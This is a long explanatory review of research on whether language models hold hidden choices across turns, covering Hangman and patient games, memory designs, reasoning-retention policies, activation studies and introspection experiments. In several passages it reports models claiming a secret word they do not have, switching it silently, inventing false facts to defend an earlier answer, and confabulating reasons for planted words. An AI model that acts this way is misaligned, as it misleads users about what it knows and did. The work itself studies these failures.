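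A host with no secret will sometimes pass by luck. If it says yes to each word independently with probability q, it passes with probability q(1 − q)⁴, which peaks at 8.2% when q = 0.2.

The researchers tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, all open-weight reasoning models. Each model played 50 games in each setup, at a temperature of 0.3. In the plain setup, the software discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, which made the model a public-only agent. The researchers ran the same test with a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

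| Game and model | Visible text only | Four retrieval memories | All reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 0–6% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 6–14% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 2–6% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 2–8% | 98% | 100% |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 0–4% | 66% | 70% |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 2–50% | 54% | 96% |
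| Patient, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 8–20% | 16% | 18% |
| Patient, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 6–28% | 82% | 56% |

The plain models' Hangman scores, at most 12% (six games out of 50), are about what luck would produce. When their reasoning was kept, the same models passed in 82% to 98% of games. A disposition can't explain this difference, because the models had the same weights, and so the same dispositions, in both setups.

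The models did strongly favour certain answers. When asked to reveal their word, the larger GPT-OSS model named "planet" most often and the smaller one "python", while the larger Qwen model leaned towards "apple". In the patient game, GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. That may be why it scored 26% there with visible text alone, and 50% with one of the retrieval memories. A host that always chooses sarcoidosis can confirm it in every copy without a memory. The paper's claim that plain models and retrieval memories fail at every scale is too strong for this model.

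The timing of the fork made little difference. When the researchers forked GPT-OSS 120B's Hangman games after two, four, six or eight turns, the plain model passed in 8% to 18% of games, depending on the turn. With all its reasoning kept, it passed in 94% to 100%. The main experiment found 82% with the reasoning kept, so scores from 50 games can evidently shift by ten points or more between runs.

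### Four ways to fail

The paper sorts the failures into four types. In leakage, the host gives the secret away before anyone asks for it. In over-confirmation, the host says yes to its revealed word and to at least one other. In state substitution, it says no to the revealed word and yes to a different one. In all denial, it says no to every candidate.

Over-confirmation was the plain GPT-OSS 120B's main failure in Hangman, and it is a clear example of retroactive coherence. Each yes fits the conversation in its own copy, so a player who saw only that copy would have no reason to doubt it. Across the copies, however, the same host confirms several different secret words.

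In the patient game, the same model mostly denied everything, as did GPT-OSS 20B. The paper suggests that the smaller model tends to reject every candidate rather than invent a secret. But the low odds on any one candidate could explain the denials just as well, as they may have in the number-guessing games.

Qwen3 32B tended to leak the diagnosis in the patient game, and its score stayed below 21% in every setup. Private notes can't help if the model reveals the answer. The paper attributes the leaks to safety training that favours openness, but it didn't test this.

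### Notes that the user doesn't see

The retrieval memories (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) failed because they store only what is in the visible conversation. They save pieces of it and look up the relevant ones before each reply. In one Hangman game, Mem0 had saved that the user wanted to guess "h" and that the game allowed six lives, both of which were already in the conversation. No secret word had been written there, so Mem0 had none to retrieve.

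The researchers' own design gives the model a short block of private notes, which the software places in its input on every turn. In one game, the notes recorded that the secret word was "planet", that the player had guessed D, A and T, and that five lives remained. The scores in the table come from a version where a separate step rewrites the notes after every reply, using the model's reasoning from that turn. This saves the word before the software discards the reasoning.

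Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games when an automatic step updated its notes, but only 12% when it chose whether to update them. Having a place to keep a secret was evidently not enough for this model, because it didn't use it reliably.

Notes did better than keeping all the reasoning in five of the eight rows of the table, although the paper treats keeping all the reasoning as an upper bound on what notes could achieve. In the patient game, GPT-OSS 120B scored 96% with notes and 54% with all its reasoning kept. Perhaps one line that states the secret is easier to use than pages of reasoning that mention it somewhere. The notes were also shorter, typically under 100 tokens, or about a tenth the length of the kept reasoning.

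The notes are still part of the transcript, but the user doesn't see them. Two games with the same visible messages can now have different transcripts, so the choice can differ between them.

### The patient with no illness

The patient game imitates a real use, in which medical students practise differential diagnosis (working out which of several possible conditions explains a patient's symptoms). The model is instructed to choose a realistic but non-obvious condition privately and answer yes/no questions about symptoms. The scripted student draws its questions from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis. The candidates at the fork are conditions that fit every answer so far.

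Suppose a student reasons well and names a condition that fits all the answers. If the model tends to deny everything, it will reject that condition, and it would have rejected the other good candidates too. If it tends to over-confirm, it could confirm different conditions for two students who received the same answers. Neither response is evidence of how well the student reasoned, because there was no fixed condition to identify.

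In one logged game, the model announced that the attending physician had privately selected a condition, but the memory attached to that game contained the questions and answers but no condition. A student is unlikely to notice that the condition is missing, since the answers within a single conversation can fit together well. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* calls such an exercise "silently flawed" and notes that tutoring makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT use.

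The developer of a training product can easily fix this by picking the illness and writing it into instructions that the student doesn't see. The Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models in Shkolnikov's experiments kept to a choice almost perfectly once their instructions stated it.

### From GALAXY to JUNGLE

The researchers also played Hangman in three consumer products on 25 November 2025: ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). All three said they had a word and answered the question "Is there an 'A'?" as if they did.

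Gemini's game is the most informative because Gemini displays a summary of its hidden reasoning. According to the summary in the first turn, the model had decided on GALAXY, and its reply showed six blanks. In the second turn, the summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini told the player that there was no A. The summary even described taking care not to change the word. JUNGLE also has six letters, so nothing in the visible conversation contradicted the new word.

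The paper calls this kind of play "deceptive compliance", which seems too harsh here. If the software discarded the first turn's reasoning, as the paper suggests, nothing in the model's input for the second turn showed that it had chosen GALAXY. The model could still have answered that its input contained no recorded word.

All three products admitted this when the researchers pressed them, but the admissions are weak evidence. The researchers had asked the model to be completely honest and to admit that it didn't have the word if it couldn't see it in the conversation. A model that fits its answers to the transcript would make the same admission after that request. The switch from GALAXY to JUNGLE is better evidence because it happened before anyone raised the subject.

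Gemini offered to fix the problem by publishing a hash of its word, a short code that is easy to compute from the word but hard to reverse. At the end, the player could check that the revealed word produced the same code. This would show whether the word had changed, but the model would still need somewhere to store the original.

### What happens to hidden reasoning between turns

The paper assumes that chat systems discard reasoning after every turn, which was once the usual practice. *Understanding the context window*, an older page of Anthropic's documentation, explained that Anthropic's software automatically stripped earlier thinking, so the model didn't see it on later turns. As of late 2026, whether earlier thinking is stripped depends on the model.

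| Developer | Earlier turns' reasoning dropped by default | Kept by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models released before GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 models |
| Anthropic | Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet through 4.5, Haiku through 4.5 | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |

OpenAI lets developers choose between the two behaviours on models that support both, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The reasoning carries over to a new request only if OpenAI's servers have stored the earlier responses or the developer sends them back.

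Whether Google's models can keep a hidden choice depends on who manages the conversation. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the server handles earlier reasoning automatically when it stores the conversation. Otherwise, developers must send the reasoning back themselves. They may not notice if they forget, because Google's *Thought signatures* recommends returning it in an ordinary Gemini 3 chat that calls no outside tools but says that leaving it out causes no error.

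When a developer's own program stores the conversation, each reply includes an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation. The program sends this copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original text into the model's input. The developer therefore has the secret word but can't read it. Any readable version of the reasoning is only a summary written by a different model.

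So the theorem covers GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their default settings, but not GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5 when they are given their earlier reasoning again. That arrangement resembles the paper's setup that kept all the reasoning, which the paper considered too costly for practical use. In that setup, each of the four models tested passed at least 82% of its Hangman games in the main experiment. Newer models may well do better, though that is an extrapolation from older and smaller ones.

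These rules apply to programs that developers write, including consumer apps, which can each handle reasoning in their own way.

### When the record goes missing

Even a model that keeps its reasoning may have no record of its choice. Current Claude models set how much they think, and Anthropic notes that they may skip thinking altogether on a simple request. "Think of a word and don't tell me" is a very simple request. If the model replies "Ready!" without writing any reasoning, no word has been recorded and the theorem applies again.

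Changing models partway through a conversation can also remove the record. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models. The software leaves out any reasoning the current model can't read, without reporting an error. The model can change without the developer asking, for instance when one model refuses a request and another takes over.

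Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 picks GALAXY in its hidden reasoning and shows six blanks. The software then hands the next turn to Claude Opus 5.5, which can't read Fable's reasoning. The player guesses A, and Opus, seeing only the blanks, says there is no A. When the conversation returns to Fable, it can read its own reasoning again, so its input contains both GALAXY and a public reply that rules GALAXY out, and whatever it says next has to contradict one of them.

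The same rules affect anyone who tests these systems by forking a conversation. A tester who copies only the visible messages leaves out the hidden reasoning. The test then treats the system as a public-only agent, and the tester could conclude that it had no secret when the original conversation held one. Changing an earlier message causes a similar problem. On Anthropic's newest models, any reasoning after the change fails a check, and the software either drops it or rejects the request. Starting with its 6.2 models, OpenAI also removes reasoning when the text before it is edited. To test the system that the user was talking to, a tester has to include the encrypted reasoning in each copy, leave the history unchanged and add the new question at the end.

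## What inside a model makes later answers fit earlier ones?

In experiments with pairs of yes/no questions, almost all of the first answer's effect on the second passed through a single pattern in the model's activations. That pattern doesn't always make the two answers more likely to agree, and it is too simple to explain how a model can name an animal that fits twelve earlier answers. To do that, models seem to collect the relevant facts from the transcript when asked for the name.

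### One word apart

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how a model's answer to one question changes its answer to another. The study covers 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong chose 120 things to ask about, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each category. Two of the questions about chess are "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Six questions make 30 ordered pairs for each thing, or 3,600 pairs in all.

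In the main version, the opening instructions tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The user asks the first question, the software supplies the model's answer as a prefill, and the model then answers the second question itself. Other researchers have used prefills to test whether a model intended its own words. Armstrong ran each pair of questions twice, once with Yes as the first answer and once with No. The two conversations differ only in that token, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

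Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds and calls the difference between the two conversations the coupling:

log-odds = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

coupling = log-odds after a forced Yes − log-odds after a forced No

Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 80% on the second question after a forced Yes on the first, and 50% after a forced No. The log-odds of the second Yes are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is 1.39. A positive coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely.

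A large coupling doesn't always change the answer. If the two probabilities were 99.9% and 99%, the log-odds would be 6.91 and 4.60 and the coupling would be 2.31, but the model would almost always say yes in both conversations. In about two thirds of Armstrong's test pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when it was asked on its own. In 21 of the models, the first answer shifted the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, where the average shift was 71 points.

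### The direction that carries a yes

At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. Armstrong recorded this list at the first answer, once when the answer was Yes and once when it was No, and subtracted one from the other:

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer and q is the question. Armstrong calls d(q) the question's commitment direction. It comes from a conversation that contains only that question.

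Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions line up. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B, measured on entities that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer. Some of this correlation could arise because similar questions produce similar states. After Armstrong controlled for the wording of the questions and for the model's state before the answer, the correlations were still 0.27 to 0.68.

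To test whether the activations cause the effect, Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction for each model. At every token, in a band of layers, he replaced the part of the state along this direction with its average value in ordinary text. In the instruction-tuned models, this left at most 15% of the coupling, whereas removing a random direction left 75% to 106%. When Armstrong sorted the pairs by the model's confidence, no group in any model kept more than 17%.

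A direction averaged over questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians probably encodes something like "the last answer was yes", because it can't encode a claim specific to one question, such as that chess is a sport. In a separate test at a single layer, the question-specific part of each direction accounted for at most 16% of the coupling. "Commitment" may therefore be too strong a word for what the first answer leaves in the model's internal state.

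Removing the direction also changed some answers to questions asked with no earlier answer to agree with. Even a gentler version, which left the first token of the text untouched, preserved only 60% of the answers to such questions in Qwen3-1.7B and 66% in Qwen3-4B. It preserved at least 90% in most of the other models. Armstrong concludes that the direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

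### When a yes makes the next yes less likely

The coupling is often negative, and coherence can explain only some of these cases. For example, a model that has just called a tomato a fruit has some reason not to call it a vegetable. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the coupling was positive for 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent and for 81% when the instructions called it a helpful assistant. The questions and the logical relations between them were the same. If the model simply chose second answers that fitted the first, changing its role should have made little difference.

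Armstrong traces the sign of the coupling mainly to how the network processes the second question. In one test, Armstrong added a fixed step towards Yes along the shared direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. This movement predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models, but the strength of the first answer's signal did not. For some questions, the step towards Yes produced a No, more often after instruction tuning.

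| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions where a step towards Yes pushes the answer towards No |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before tuning | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before tuning | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, before tuning | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (same base model, later tuning) | 12% | 96% |

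Three base models are too few to establish what tuning does in general, but the two Qwen3-4B versions started from the same weights, so their differences show how much tuning can matter.

The parts of the network that pick up the signal also vary. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the three smallest tuned models, ten heads were enough to reproduce the whole coupling, but in the two largest, the top ten reproduced only 28% to 40%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the ten heads that mattered most when the model answered as a survey respondent had the opposite effect when it answered as the assistant. Five other models that Armstrong checked used broadly similar heads in both roles.

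So a contradiction doesn't show that a model ignored its earlier answer. The earlier answer may have caused it.

### Whose answer was it?

Armstrong's software chose the first answer, so a second answer that agrees with it can't show that the model believed the first one beforehand. Qwen3-0.6B is a clear example because its coupling was positive for every pair and its average shift was large. It leaned heavily towards Yes after a forced Yes, and towards No after a forced No. Two people who each read only one of these conversations might credit the model with opposite settled opinions.

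Models can still have stable opinions. When asked only the second question, most of the larger models were nearly certain of their answer, and forcing a first answer seldom changed this much. But to learn whether a model would have given that first answer unforced, we have to ask the first question in a separate conversation.

Forced answers are also unusual. In ordinary use the model writes its own first answer, which may well reflect a real preference. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then let the model change its answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most versions, the second prompt also included advice attributed to another model.

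Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice was blanked out, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed some hidden ones. The model had received no new information in that condition, so a user who asked "Are you sure?" would have seen perfect stability even though the model's underlying state was less stable. Showing Gemma its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

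Simple copying doesn't explain the model's preference for its visible earlier answer. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and in some runs Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned these planted answers 74.5% of the time but changed its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time, so it evidently still used the question. The preference also disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, so it depended partly on whose answer it appeared to be.

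### Defending a mistake

A model that sticks to a wrong answer may have to invent facts to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

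"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with Yes or No. Working out whether a large number is prime takes many steps, so a model that begins this way answers before it has written any of them. Once that answer is in the transcript, the explanation tends to fit it.

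Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims from the explanations and put them to the same model in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. This separate-context check suggests that many of the claims came from the need to support the first word, not from ignorance. The percentages may be too high, though, because every claim in the check was false, so a model that tends to say no would also have done well.

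Telling the models to think step by step cut their errors sharply, to none on the senator questions. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, about 95% of its explanations contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning can lead to further errors, as a wrong first word can. Reasoning also helps less if the model has settled on an answer before it starts to write.

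Later studies found the same kind of effect in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but the larger model was less likely to make a false claim after either kind of claim. After a supported claim, the chance of a false one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Together with the ratios, these figures imply that the chance after a false claim fell from about 80% to 50%. The ratio rose because the chance fell more after supported claims.

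False claims could also cluster because some topics are obscure. Chakrabarti therefore intervened in the text between one false claim and the next, using a stronger model to make word choices less likely where the two models' disagreement was most unusual. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. Some of this effect may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although Chakrabarti held the average disagreement fixed to guard against that.

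Errors in a model's earlier replies can also lead to new errors when the model has no need to defend the old ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong. Models did worse at turn 100 when their history contained more errors, even models with over 200 billion parameters. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so the new mistakes didn't make the record more coherent. The models seem to have imitated a speaker who makes mistakes.

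Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning protects a model less when the task requires it to look at earlier attempts. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each one before solving the problem from scratch. On a set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% correct to 18% when shown one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%, though it lost about six percentage points on the 2025 set. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

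Cheng and colleagues tested models on a number puzzle where each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. When models were shown a wrong solution, their new attempts were closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. The wrong solutions were someone else's work, so the effect can't come only from a tendency to stay consistent with their own words. This seems to conflict with the finding that answers credited to another model didn't influence Gemma, but a page of worked reasoning gives a model much more to reuse than a single letter.

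Models can resist the pull to fit their earlier answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, though all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Confidence helps some models more than others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without two earlier mistakes in their own turns. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problems it solved reliably without the mistakes were mostly the ones it still solved with them. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13.

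### Working out the answer when someone asks

To fit many earlier answers at once, a model has to combine facts from different parts of the transcript. For example, naming an animal that is alive, heavier than a person and lives in water takes more than a signal that the last answer was yes. The model could update a picture of the situation as it reads, or combine the facts only when it reaches a question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence that models mostly combine them at the question.

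Their task describes seven boxes and then changes what is in them. In a typical text, an apple starts in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. Then a watch is added to Box 1, the apple is moved there too, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at that final "the". Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

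One set of probes predicted which box held each object. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Once a question about Box 1 appeared in the text, the model had a clear record of what was in that box, but no comparably clear record of the other boxes. Tang and colleagues also looked for up-to-date contents at the phrases that described each change, and didn't find them.

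The model does some of the work as it reads. When the text says to remove an object, the model marks that object as removed, and erasing the mark makes it list the object again. But the mark doesn't record which box the object was in. Suppose a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat. A model that kept track of each box would still list the hat in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

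Probes can miss information stored in a form they can't read, so these results don't prove that no running picture exists. Networks of this type can keep one. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on records of Othello games kept a readable picture of the board. But ordinary language models seem not to keep one when they can work out the answer later from the text.

An answer can also be fixed before the model has computed it. In the box example, the text determines what is in Box 1, so copies of the conversation forked before the question should all give the same answer, apart from errors, even if the model hadn't worked it out by then.

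### Refitting on purpose

In fiction, this kind of refitting could be useful. The writer Gwern proposes it for interactive stories in *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*. A "retcon", short for retroactive continuity, changes a story's background to suit later events. At intervals, the software would discard its hidden plot and have the model invent several new explanations for everything the player has seen. It would keep a short description of the world behind the best explanation and continue from there, so that the story would always seem planned around the player, even one who wandered off. Gwern hasn't tested the idea, and would limit it with a "commitment budget" that makes a hidden fact harder to change once it has had visible consequences. A detective game, for example, couldn't keep changing the culprit after the player had examined the clues.

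## Can a model intend something before it speaks, and check that intention later?

Some models settle on a topic before they write the first word of a reply. In some experiments, a model's later account of its reply has depended on its earlier activations, not only on the text. This doesn't happen reliably, and the account can still include invented reasons. In ordinary use, the transcript determines the model's state, so a model that consults its earlier state can give the same answers as one that rereads the text. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the activations directly while keeping the text the same, and the strongest evidence comes from experiments of this kind.

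### A topic before the first word

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave eight open-ended prompts to the tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and to the base model it was tuned from. One prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They drew 50 replies to each prompt from each model at temperature 1. In all eight domains, the tuned model's replies covered fewer topics, and a larger share of them were about the most common one.

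All 50 replies start from the same state at the end of the prompt, so if most of them reach the same topic, that state must already make the topic likely. This kind of intention is a disposition, like the pull towards 7, because every new run of the prompt would share it. The result doesn't show whether the model has worked out its topic by the end of the prompt or works it out as it writes.

G. and Lindsey then forced the model onto a different topic. They took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's own reply to a specific prompt, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." They placed this opening after either the specific prompt or the open-ended one about food, let the model continue, and measured its uncertainty about each next token. Their measure was entropy:

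H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), with the sum running over all candidate tokens i.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

In every domain, the tuned model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open-ended prompt. The base model showed the reverse. Tuning therefore seems to give the model a topic of its own, so that its predictions are less certain after an opening on another topic, even one it wrote itself.

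The two prompts differ in more than the model's plan, though. "Haggis is" would be a natural way to begin a description of haggis, but an odd way to begin a reply to "Think of a food", whatever food the model favours. G. and Lindsey also found that unlikely tokens generally raise the entropy of what follows, and that adding the model's internal pattern for surprise has the same effect. An unlikely opening is therefore enough to raise the entropy, even if the model doesn't compare its reply with a stored plan.

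### Swapping the stored question

Next, G. and Lindsey asked Llama about its replies directly. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. They instructed it to answer the user's question, examine its answer, and end by judging whether the answer had a prefill.

They then replaced the numbers stored for the user's message (its keys and values) with those computed from the paired prompt, leaving the words of the reply unchanged. They did this in both directions, once to create a false alarm and once to hide a real prefill.

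| | Creating a false alarm | Hiding a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | "Think of a food…" | "Think of a food…" |
| Beginning of the reply | the model's own, on its own topic | a prefill, such as "Haggis is" |
| Stored numbers swapped in | from "Describe haggis…" | from "Describe haggis…" |
| Verdict before the swap | not prefilled | prefilled, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Verdict after the swap | prefilled, in 8 of 8 domains | probability of "prefilled" below 0.01 in 4 of 5 domains and 0.16 in the fifth |

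The second test covered only food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology, because short prefills reliably triggered detection in those five. The fifth domain in the last row is chemical elements. The figure of 8 out of 8 is somewhat generous, because G. and Lindsey tried starting the swap at different moments and counted a domain if the swap worked at any of them. Starting at the first token of the reply worked in five of the eight domains.

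The swap also worked when G. and Lindsey made it after the reply was complete, just before the model began its analysis. The model must therefore use the numbers stored for the user's message when it produces its verdict. The verdict doesn't seem to depend on the surprise signal that affects entropy, because it stayed the same when they applied only the part of the change that lay along the model's patterns for surprise and entropy. The rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

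They take this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares its reply with that topic. But those stored numbers also encode the user's question. If the model simply rereads the conversation, the swap would give it something like "Describe haggis" above an answer about pizza, a mismatch that suggests a prefill. In the other direction, it would give "Describe haggis" above "Haggis is", which looks normal. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on what the model stored earlier, but not whether the model stored a plan or only the question.

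The model's stated reasons are also doubtful. In a sample reply about a colour, Llama justified its verdict by saying the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone, but the instructions had told it to look for changes in style. The swap can reverse a verdict without changing a word of the reply, so the reply's style can't be the whole explanation.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), comes closer to changing the plan alone. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically said it was an accident.

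Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a concept injection, a form of steering. He obtained a pattern for bread by recording the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. He added this pattern to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the forced word. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had intended.

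Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, with controls for both the content and the timing of the injection.

| Concept injected | Where | What the model tends to say about "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | It was an accident |
| Bread | On the sentence, before the forced word | More often, it was intended |
| Another word | On the sentence, before the forced word | Acceptance rises less than with the matching concept |
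| Bread | On the question, after the forced word | It was an accident, as often as without an injection |

The transcript is the same in every row, so a model that judged only by the text would answer the same way each time. The last row rules out another explanation, that an active concept of bread makes the model say yes to anything about bread. If that were true, the late injection should have worked at least as well as the early one, because it acted on the question the model was answering. Only the early injection worked, so the answer must depend on the model's state from before the word appeared.

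It is less clear that this state should be called an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable association. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but it could do that and still connect the sentence with bread. The injection may also have made the forced word less surprising, and the model may have used a record of that surprise. Lindsey suggests that parts of the network compare the word in the reply with the prediction stored just before it. On any of these readings, the model used something that wasn't in the text.

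The model also confabulated when it accepted the word. The software chose "bread" and the researcher supplied the concept, but the model explained why the word had come to mind. In one example it gave such an explanation confidently, while in the bread example it withdrew its explanation, evidently because it was too strange. The "yes" in these replies depended on a real earlier state, but the reason was made up afterwards. An answer that depends on an earlier state can still be false if someone has tampered with that state, and here the "yes" was wrong because the model hadn't chosen the word.

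Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, from 2025. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. It had no such effect about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at reporting injected concepts. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

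### Recognising planted text from the text itself

A model can also reject planted words as not its own without checking an earlier state, because the text can show that the model didn't write them. G. and Lindsey had five tuned models continue their own replies and one another's, and each model was least uncertain when continuing its own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 units of entropy in models with about 70 billion.

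Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models without changing their activations. They asked each model to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of its text had been planted.

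Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as planted. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the planted reasoning. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text as planted, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

One of these two responses often occurred without the other. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without flagging the insertion in 28% of trials, and flagged it but went along with it in only 4%. Returning to the usual answer doesn't require memory of an earlier intention. The researchers chose questions on which the model's preference was stable, and a stable preference in the weights would produce the same answer again.

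In more realistic tests, the models' judgments about authorship often depended on the wrong things. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every session, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question about replies with forced openings. The models claimed an average of 25.3% of these replies as intended.

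A model's claim that it didn't mean an earlier sentence is weak evidence that it remembers what it did mean. The model may be reacting to the sentence's style, its content or a stray tag. Lindsey's experiment provides stronger evidence because the model's answer changed while the text, including the planted word, stayed the same.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, the user tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before writing the word for the injected concept, so that it can't infer the injection from its own reply. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

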